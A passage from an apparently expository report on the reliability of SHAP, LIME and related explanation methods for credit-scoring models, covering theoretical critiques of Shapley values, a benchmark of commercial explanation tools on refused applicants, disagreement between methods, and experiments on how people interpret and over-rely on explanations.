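Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, since it gives 0.5 for each. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that a value near zero does not justify this conclusion.

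The inequality describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are misleading for most models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, and the sign of the attribution differed from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. In their experiments with trained neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed about as well as guessing on most tasks.

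Several kinds of evidence remain valid despite the theorem. In a linear model, attributions reveal the slope. For very small changes, the gradient at the applicant's own position is reliable. The theorem does not formally cover tree-based models, because they predict in steps, but the example with two models works equally well with steps. A monotonicity constraint would rule out the model that peaks early, but the validator would then learn the direction from the constraint and would not need the attribution.

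The most general remedy is to query the model directly. For models whose output can change only as fast as their inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such movement more than 90% of the time and gives no false alarms. For one feature, their formula gives about five queries. The sample clause concerns whether each effect runs in the expected direction. The sign of a SHAP value can't establish that, but an ICE plot can, over the cases and values it covers, because it shows the results of direct queries.

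### Features that get credit without affecting the decision

A second line of criticism concerns which features deserve any credit for a particular prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction, meaning that fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any of its features were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

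Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, here called A and B. The model's outputs are:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1, and the model outputs 1. As long as A stays at 1, B makes no difference to the output, so A is relevant and B is irrelevant. The reference value is 0.75, the equally weighted average output over all four combinations of A and B. If A is fixed first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1, and fixing B then adds nothing. If B is fixed first, the average rises to 1.25, and fixing A brings it back down to 1. A's Shapley value is the average of 0.25 and −0.25, which is zero, while B's is the average of 0 and 0.5, which is 0.25.

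The arithmetic is correct, and every property holds. The dummy property guarantees zero only for a feature that never matters, and B matters a lot when A is 0. Shapley values describe how the output came to differ from the average, while relevance concerns what keeps the output from changing. A refused applicant who asks which facts determined the refusal is closer to asking about relevance. The lender's example with a threshold of 0.12 has a milder form of this problem because card use received part of the score but could not affect the decision.

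An irrelevant feature can receive the largest importance score. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree with four features in which changing any one of three would reverse the decision. Each of those three scores −0.1198, while the irrelevant fourth scores 0.1719. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input.

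That percentage overstates how common the problem is for individual predictions. The misranking affected about 10% of them, and an irrelevant feature came first in only 0.16%. The count also weights every possible function equally, though most look nothing like a credit model. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes-or-no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output changes only gradually, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats it for models that predict amounts.

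### Corrected scores and their cost

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". A year later, Létoffé and colleagues attributed the problem to the usual choice of $v$ and kept the Shapley formula. Their main correction sets $v$ to 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. A feature then gets a Shapley value of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the example with A and B, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

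The corrected scores describe the decision but no longer add up to a difference in risk, so they can't replace ordinary attributions in a file that has to account for the score. They can also be slow to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, even for some types of model whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that a cleverer formula won't help, because even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classes of model.

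Researchers have therefore looked for approximations and easier cases. *The Explanation Game* (2025) presents nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes a different score, based on the cases that would reverse the decision with the fewest changes. A feature scores highly if holding it fixed rules out many of these cases. The score is quick to compute for a single decision tree, but that doesn't help a lender whose model combines a thousand trees.

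Létoffé and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, sSHAP, that takes little extra computation. It runs ordinary SHAP on whether the prediction stays the same instead of on the prediction itself. On six small trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. The trees came from an earlier paper on SHAP's failures, so the test favoured sSHAP. For a model that outputs only yes or no, sSHAP is essentially the same as SHAP and can still misrank features.

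A lender with a numerical score can apply the same idea by explaining the refusal instead of the score. At the threshold of 0.12, and compared with an applicant who has neither problem, the explanation then attributes the refusal entirely to late payments and not to card use. This is a sensible setting for refusal notices, though the lender should still confirm the listed reasons by changing the corresponding inputs and rerunning the model.

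### Explanations from an interested party

All these results assume that whoever computes the explanation wants it to be right. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) questions that assumption. Everyone benefits from an accurate explanation when a developer is looking for a fault, or when a company builds a tool for detecting skin cancer with the doctors who will use it. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to contest the decision, while the bank wants it to stand.

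An explanation helps the applicant to contest the refusal, or to do better next time, only if it is true. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason that even an expert could find. Explanation methods start from different plausible assumptions and often disagree, so the bank can choose among several defensible explanations and has a motive to prefer the one that is hardest to challenge. A party with an interest in the outcome can also make an explanation misleading. The applicant usually gets only one explanation, and so has no track record by which to judge whether the bank's explanations can be trusted.

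Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that anyone who wants to deny operators any discretion must forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

The argument is strongest where the bank chooses the method after seeing the results. If a policy fixes the method, reference group and settings in advance, only one set of exact interventional Shapley values is correct, and a validator can reproduce it. The bank still has some discretion because it chooses the model and writes the policy. In the US, the bank also has a legal duty to give accurate reasons, so it risks penalties if anybody discovers a false one.

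Supervisors have noted the argument. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite it among the limitations of explanation techniques, under the point that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. The argument also applies inside an organisation. A developer who wants a model approved has an interest in presenting a reassuring chart, which is another reason for the validator to rerun the analysis.

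### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even an accurate explanation from a disinterested party describes only the model. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses a disease from features such as age and blood pressure. If the real cause is smoking, which the data do not record, the explanation may name age. This can be correct about how the model made its prediction while being wrong about what caused the disease.

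The same gap exists in lending. In the model that uses only late payments, the interventional attribution for card use is zero, but high card use may still cause late payments, for instance because a borrower with no credit left can't cover an unexpected bill. The conditional attribution of 0.055 doesn't show that high card use causes late payments, because both may result from something outside the data, such as losing a job.

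Attributions can support an organisation's claim to know its model's main drivers, because that claim is about the model. Whether those drivers are sensible is partly a question about borrowers, which the validator has to answer with other evidence. In the sample record, explaining the odd effect of credit enquiries required knowledge of a promotional campaign. Advice to customers needs even more evidence. To find out whether paying down cards prevents defaults, a lender could offer a random half of its borrowers help with paying down their cards, then compare the two halves' later default rates.

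## Controlled tests of whether the tools are accurate and agree

The mathematical results show what can go wrong with an explanation, but not how often this happens in a credit model trained on real data. The fullest test of this is a joint project by FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave the same credit models to seven companies that sell explanation tools and set them tasks that US lenders face, such as finding the reasons for a refusal. They also ran free versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the work, and the results do not show which company's tool did best.

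### A test on 3,000 refused applicants

The data came from a US credit bureau and covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted serious trouble with any credit card within two years, which happened to about 15% of the people whose outcome was known. Two complex models, an XGBoost model and a neural network, used 652 features, while a logistic regression and a small neural network used 44. The XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.820 for the logistic regression.

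The researchers assumed that the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, and randomly sampled 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model put above that threshold. They had each tool identify four drivers of each refusal, because US refusal notices usually list no more than four reasons.

Five companies completed this task, and the researchers added four sets of answers of their own. Four of the nine sets came from ranking features by signed SHAP value, which picks the features that raised the applicant's risk the most. Two came from ranking by absolute SHAP value, which can pick a feature that lowered the risk. The other three came from LIME.

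Blattner and colleagues checked the answers in two ways. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked at the model's decision on another applicant with very similar values on the four named features. If those features account for the refusal, the model should refuse the similar applicant too, so a low acceptance rate is a good result.

In the perturbation test, the researchers improved the four named features, left the rest of the application unchanged and ran the model again. If the explanation is good, predicted risk should fall substantially. They compared this fall with the effect of changing four random features and of changing the four features most closely correlated with the named ones.

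The nearest-neighbour test alone would be too lenient. For example, the lender's model uses only late payments and ignores card use, but 200 of the 300 past applicants with high card use also had late payments. If a tool wrongly named high card use as the reason for a refusal, the test would show that the model refused two-thirds of applicants with high card use, compared with 30% of all applicants, so the explanation would seem correct. The perturbation test would expose the mistake, because changing card use does not change the score.

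### How accurate the tools were

The table gives averages for the tools of each type. The complex models are the XGBoost model and the large neural network.

| | Signed SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Look-alikes accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted risk | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Applicants approved after the change | 13% | 3% | 2% |
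| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Look-alikes accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Change in predicted risk | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
| Applicants approved after the change | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than picking features at random, and changing the features it selected often raised the predicted risk. The signed SHAP tools did better than the random and correlated features on both models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can, in the worst case, be no better than guessing at predicting the effect of a change, but that was not the typical case here.

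The two tools that ranked features by absolute SHAP value had an acceptance rate of roughly 19% among look-alikes, several times that of the signed tools, even though both groups started from the same kind of numbers. A policy that requires "SHAP-based reasons" for refusals should therefore say that only features that raised the risk qualify as reasons. Blattner and colleagues found that the free tools did about as well as the companies' versions, so paying for a tool mattered much less than how it ranked features.

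The gap between SHAP and LIME narrowed for the logistic regression, and LIME did better than SHAP on the perturbation test. This makes sense because LIME's coefficients and the perturbation test both concern the effect of changing a feature, and over a small range a straight line approximates a logistic regression much better than it does a model with hundreds of interacting features.

Even good explanations rarely pointed to a change that would have reversed the decision. On the complex models, changing the four drivers identified by the best tool won approval for only 15% of applicants. For the models that the companies built themselves, the figure ranged from 11% to 38%. This was partly because some applicants were far above the 10% threshold and the researchers kept every changed value within the range found in the data. The main reason, though, is that a complex model spreads its weight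 over many related features. It may have separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and improving one doesn't change the others.

These correlations explain why the results of the two tests are consistent. An applicant who resembles another on four features usually resembles them on many related ones too, so the model tends to refuse both. The perturbation test changes only the four features, leaving the related ones unchanged. A named feature is therefore best read as a label for a group of related facts, and "late mortgage payments" is a more accurate reason than the single feature that happened to come first.

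### What a test can show when nobody knows the true explanation

Blattner and colleagues could compare the tools with each other and with the two benchmarks, but they could not confirm that the named features were the most important ones, because nobody has a list of the true reasons why a model with 652 features refused a particular person. Outperforming random features is easy in a complex model because most of its features hardly matter, so outperforming closely correlated features is much better evidence that a tool has found what the model uses.

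*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) discusses two other ways to test an explanation, both from earlier research. One is to use a model whose true feature importances are known, which is seldom possible with a black box in real use. A validator can still catch gross errors by trying a tool on an artificial model, such as the two-feature example, but a tool that passes may still fail on the lender's own model.

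Another test is to retrain the model without the features that the explanation ranked highest and measure how much accuracy it loses. This requires access to the training process, which the buyer of a supplier's model may not have. Like permutation importance, it can also understate the importance of overlapping features, because the retrained model can use one in place of another.

The percentages are also averages, so a good result does not show that any particular notice is right. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year, an acceptance rate of 4% means that in about 4,000 cases the model would approve someone nearly the same as the refused applicant on all four stated features. The test can flag these cases for review.

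The study also did not test the notices themselves. Lenders translate features into standard reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but the researchers could not test that step because the credit bureau required them to hide some feature names. The models had also been revised much less than a lender's would be. The test procedure is more useful to a lender than the exact percentages because a validator can repeat it on the lender's own model. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary for policymakers, recommends the procedure as a starting point and adds that no single tool did best on every task.

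### How often methods disagree

If two methods give different reasons for the same prediction, at least one may be wrong, or they may measure different things. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the explanations disagreed. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

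Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons.

Suppose two tools explain the same refusal. Tool A ranks late payments first, card use second and income third, with income lowering the risk and the others raising it. Tool B ranks card use first, late payments second and income third, and all three raise the risk.

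| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both tools name | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both name in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both name with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
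| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both put in the same order | 2 of 3 |

Two explanations can score anywhere from zero to full agreement depending on the measure used, so a policy that requires two methods to "agree" has to specify the measure. For refusal notices, sign agreement on the top four features is a sensible choice, because a notice lists reasons that counted against the applicant and US rules do not require it to rank them.

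Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods to models trained on four datasets. On COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 US criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked features in negatively correlated orders for some of the neural network's predictions. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

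On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed on 95% of the top regions, but Integrated Gradients' and SmoothGrad's rankings of single pixels had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

Random sampling probably does not explain the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. The methods' different aims probably explain some of it. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case, measure slopes. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value estimate contributions. On the tabular data, the methods within each pair agreed closely, but the two pairs can disagree without any of the methods being wrong.

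### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was shown, and the method that multiplies gradients by feature values only 7% of the time. For about a third of their reasons, participants cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and for another third they said the explanation matched their intuition.

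Validators can't reliably judge whether an explanation is accurate by how plausible it looks. If a model has learned something odd, an accurate explanation of it will look odd too, and a validator who prefers the more plausible chart will reject the evidence of the fault.

Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, five had no way of deciding, and only two proposed measuring fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% for people who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do is 12 of these 14 people, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. A policy can avoid the problem by naming the method in advance and requiring the developer to justify it with tests like those of Blattner and colleagues.

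### Agreement between tools that do the same job

The credit study measures disagreement more cleanly because every tool had the same task. On the complex models, two signed SHAP tools agreed on an average of 1.8 out of four drivers for the same applicant, while two LIME tools agreed on only 0.3. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for SHAP and 1.1 for LIME.

Blattner and colleagues write that much of the disagreement between accurate tools disappears when related features are grouped, but their figures for refusal reasons only partly support this. Sorting the features into 14 types of information, such as credit limits or severe delinquency, raised the overlap between signed SHAP tools on the complex models from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four. Sorting them into four loan types raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories a good deal of overlap would occur by chance. Two lenders using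 the same complex model and equally accurate tools could still send an applicant noticeably different reasons.

US rules accept more than one method of choosing reasons, so a validator should not reject a developer's four reasons merely because a second tool gives different ones. The validator can run the perturbation test on both sets and see whether either set does clearly worse.

Changing the model altered the reasons even more. When the same signed SHAP tool explained the XGBoost model and the large neural network, only 30% of the drivers matched, although the two models were almost equally accurate. The models may have learned different patterns, so the researchers do not regard the mismatch as a fault in the tools. But a lender that replaces its model cannot assume that the reasons it tested still hold.

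The study also used each tool to list the ten features that mattered most to a model overall, the kind of list the sample clause requires. SHAP did well. Across the logistic regression and the two complex models, 14 of 16 SHAP-based lists outperformed both random and correlated features in a perturbation test. Both failures involved the XGBoost model, so a validator still has to test the particular version of SHAP and its settings.

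Grouping features raised agreement far more for these global lists. On the complex models, two SHAP-based lists shared only 2.7 of their ten features on average, but 8 of 10 once the researchers sorted the features into the 14 types of information. Permutation importance reached only 4 of 10 after the same sorting, so grouping does not always produce high agreement. If a lender required eight of the ten main features to match, most comparisons between SHAP tools would fail if it counted single features, and about half or more would pass if it counted types.

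Some companies also tried to explain why a model behaved differently on data from another period. The best tools from the first task identified features behind the changes in predictions and accuracy. Methods that searched specifically for features whose values or importance had shifted did no better, even though they were given a sample of the new data. An organisation that monitors a model for changes therefore has reason to start with the features it has already recorded as the model's main drivers.

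### Paths to approval

The companies also had to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. The researchers told them which features a person could change in that time and how much each one typically changes.

| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved | Changes outside the range seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
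| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages don't show the trade-off between how many applicants a tool could get approved and how many changes it suggested. One tool found changes that would get 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model, but it needed an average of 235 per person. The least successful tool suggested four changes and got 7% approved. Nobody could act on a list of 235 changes, even if many would follow from a single action such as paying off a credit card.

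The task was deliberately hard because the sample included people with no realistic prospect of a loan. The companies also did not know which features tend to change together. Paying down a credit card lowers several measures of debt at once, and ignoring this makes approval look harder than it is. If the applicant pays off the card with a personal loan, ignoring the new debt makes approval look easier than it is.

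Different companies rarely gave the same advice. For 62% to 88% of applicants, depending on the model, two suggested paths had no feature in common. About a third of applicants received a path that shared no feature with the reasons the same company gave for the refusal. An accurate list of reasons is therefore weak evidence that a lender can give useful advice, so a policy that promises both should require a separate test of each.

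### Finding and reducing discrimination

Blattner and colleagues tested whether a lender could use explanations to find the features behind a racial disparity and reduce the disparity by removing them. The credit data did not record race, so they inferred it from names and addresses, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants. Their main measure was the adverse impact ratio, the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and many firms use 0.8 as a benchmark.

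Each tool identified ten drivers of the disparity. The researchers then reweighted the applicants so that one of these features, such as the number of bankruptcies, had the same distribution in both groups. Equalising one feature identified by SHAP-based tools raised the adverse impact ratio by an average of 0.17, and the features these tools identified beat randomly chosen ones 98% of the time. Tools based on LIME or permutation importance did almost as well.

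Three tools that ignored how much the model relied on each feature raised the ratio by only 0.06 and beat random features 19% of the time. Two of them used versions of "leave-one-out", a method lenders have widely used with older models. This method removes or neutralises one feature at a time and checks whether the disparity shrinks, and it works badly when features act in combination.

Reweighting also changes everything correlated with the chosen feature. For example, people with several bankruptcies tend to have other problems on their records. When the researchers instead changed only the ten named features, the results were much weaker. For the XGBoost model, 68% of the answers narrowed the gap between the groups' average predicted risks, but only 4% improved the adverse impact ratio at the 10% threshold. The tools could find features associated with a disparity, but those features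 alone may not have caused it.

Removing the named features, which two companies recommended for the XGBoost model, did little good. The better attempt reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, while the worse ones lost accuracy without making the model any fairer. The results for the logistic regression were somewhat better, partly because the researchers replaced the removed features with others. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) conclude that the traditional link between finding the drivers of a disparity and reducing it may be weaker for machine-learning models.

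Automated searches, which train many alternative models to find ones that predict well with small disparities, worked better. For the XGBoost model, at a more generous threshold of 20%, the original versions approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of majority applicants. The fairest alternatives from three searches raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points without lowering majority approvals. They also approved more people who went on to default, so a lender still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

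FinRegLab suggests that the searches did better because they took more features into account. It also notes that lenders usually check for disparities late in development, when a separate compliance team can do little except drop or adjust a few features. With an automated search, lenders consider fairness while they build the model.

Two of the three searches used race data during training, which some lenders fear would break the US ban on treating applicants differently by race. The third did not use it when choosing models. In a later round with a different mix of applicants, the companies had to work without race data. Reaching the same level of fairness then lowered AUC by an extra 1 to 2 percentage points, so the companies could still search without race data, but less efficiently.

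To support a claim that a model does not discriminate, the developer should file the alternative models it tried along with the comparison of approval rates. A list of the features that most influence the model's decisions can still alert a reviewer to one that the lender would not want to defend in public, even if using it is legal.

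## Experiments on how people read explanations

An accurate explanation is poor evidence of compliance if the person approving it misreads it. A validator who mistakes a Shapley value for a probability has not checked the model, and neither has a loan officer who accepts a bad score because it came with a chart. Most experiments on such mistakes involve data scientists or members of the public.

### Data scientists

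In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Each participant had either SHAP or the readable additive model in InterpretML. The exercise contained six common problems, most of which the researchers had planted. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

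Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of suspicion counted as noticing. Only four questioned the jump at 38. Another said of it, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Because their first study had only eleven participants, Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. Although everyone had access to a tutorial, only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on a chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could for a global chart. The marking was strict, but about half showed no understanding, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

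Some randomly chosen participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. They were less confident in the model than the other participants were, but about as confident in the explanation and just as willing to deploy the model. Few people in any group voiced suspicions.

A data scientist's signature on a SHAP chart is therefore weak evidence that anyone understood it. For stronger evidence, a policy can require the validator to write out what one bar means. In the two-feature example, a correct answer would be that late payments account for 0.20 of the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and that of someone with neither problem.

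InterpretML users read their tool's charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and with less mental effort. The two tools explained different models, so the charts may not be the only cause of the difference. The result still supports using readable models, for a reason that comparisons of predictive accuracy leave out.

### Whether a readable model helps people catch its errors

The case for directly interpretable models assumes that people who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same flats and predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients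 or a black box.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were much better than the rest at guessing the model's predictions. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But this group followed the model's predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box followed theirs.

The last flat had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When they changed the procedure in two later experiments, the gap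 disappeared.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Lenders and other organisations often give staff an explanation of a model's output to help them decide whether to follow it. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on this kind of decision. The outcome was how often people sorted cases correctly. The table gives the differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

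| Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 |
| – examples of similar cases | 0.07 (not significant) |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 (not significant) |

The comparison with AI alone covers 7,706 participants. A difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. The weaker studies found the largest benefits, so the real effect may be smaller. The differences between types of explanation could be due to chance, so a policy has little basis for preferring one type for this purpose.

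A near-zero average effect on accuracy can hide a change in behaviour. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not change accuracy significantly, but they made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong (over-reliance).

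Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the explanation makes reviewers a little less willing to overrule it:

| | Reviewer sees the score only | Reviewer also sees an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors corrected, out of 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Correct predictions overruled, out of 900 | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong final decisions | 150 | 150 |

Overall accuracy is the same, but the reviewer misses ten more of the model's errors. In both columns, the reviewer also does worse than the model alone. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that, for the ordinary flats, people would on average have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

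*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) also found increased reliance on the AI, with clear patterns of over-reliance. The study had 306 people decide on loan applications and compared a dashboard of explanations with an assistant that explained the AI in conversation.

Some explanations do help. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a study in which factory inspectors looked for defects in circuit boards. Heatmaps showing where the AI had found a fault raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This measure gives equal weight to good and defective boards. An inspector can look at the highlighted part and see whether it is damaged. A loan officer who reads that late payments added 0.20 to the risk can confirm that the applicant paid late, but cannot tell whether 0.20 is the right amount.

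### Turning Shapley values into prose

Many business staff cannot use a SHAP chart. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals, including regulators, for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025). One interviewee had shown SHAP plots to a business team, but the team was used to regression coefficients and did not understand the plots, so the interviewee translated them by hand into categories such as "linear" and "inverse". Another reported using language models to make Shapley values easier to understand.

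Truss and colleagues tested this approach on 128 people recruited online. Participants saw seven charts, including SHAP and LIME plots, both with and without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the prediction by 0.26. The gain was largest for people with the least experience of such charts. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) similarly reports that text tailored to the reader's background clearly helped laypeople but made little difference to experts.

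These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and nobody checked whether they were right. Truss and colleagues had told the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy in its descriptions of the charts, so participants who saw the circuit-board heatmap also read about the inspectors' success. Some of the extra trust may have come from that.

Explanations can easily raise trust, but higher trust is the wrong goal when the model is faulty. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study with 213 participants, pictures, rules and prose all raised trust, with no significant difference between them. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models and found that the better people understood a display, the less they trusted the model. An organisation that picks a format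 by asking staff which one they trust most could therefore choose the one that makes bias hardest to notice.

There is better evidence that prose can improve real understanding. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Martens and colleagues in which people who read stories based on SHAP values answered objective questions about the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw output. The stories did not change how often people agreed with the AI.

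It is less certain that better understanding leads to better decisions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) added prose to SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use, but readers' accuracy did not improve on any of the five tasks. When asked to judge the size of the forecast's error, readers chose the right band 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the prose. When the inputs were unlike the training data, the prose made readers less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable.

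The readers in this experiment were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same language models that had written the prose, so the result is only a warning about what might happen with human readers. It applies more directly to an organisation that has a language model review its validation files.

Turning attributions into prose can also introduce errors. One professional whom Evite and colleagues interviewed warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and stressed constant manual checking. An organisation that files prose explanations should keep the original attributions with them, so that a validator can compare every number and direction of effect.

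### Applicants, validators and auditors

Experiments with refused applicants, validators or auditors are scarce. Participants in the loan study took the role of the lender, and Evite and colleagues asked professionals for their views without testing whether they could read an explanation correctly. Results from other readers may not apply to these groups, because their tasks differ. An applicant needs to recognise a false entry in the record or decide whether to contest the refusal. An auditor needs to notice that a chart belongs to an older version of the model.

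An organisation can test its own staff on these tasks. It could give auditors ten compliance files, including three that contain a chart from the wrong version or leave out the reference group, and count how many of the three they catch. It could also show sample refusal notices to people who have applied for credit and ask them to explain the reasons in their own words.

### Human review as a safeguard

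Policies often allow the use of an opaque model if a person reviews its decisions using an explanation, which should give the reviewer grounds to overrule a bad score. The experiments give no reason to assume that reviewers catch more errors when they have an explanation, and they may catch fewer. A record that a reviewer received an explanation and approved the decision therefore can't support a claim that human review corrects the model's mistakes.

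The share of wrong predictions that reviewers overrule, along with the share of correct ones, would be better evidence. Since lenders have no repayment data for refused applicants, they can add test applications with known faults, such as an income with a digit missing, and measure how often reviewers stop them with and without the explanation. A lender would need about 350 test applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, as in the invented figures above.

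### The case for training and better design

The disappointing results may be due more to how researchers introduce explanations than to the explanations themselves. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone. It attributes this pessimistic conclusion to too little attention to human learning. Most experiments last under an hour, while a loan officer may use the same model for years.

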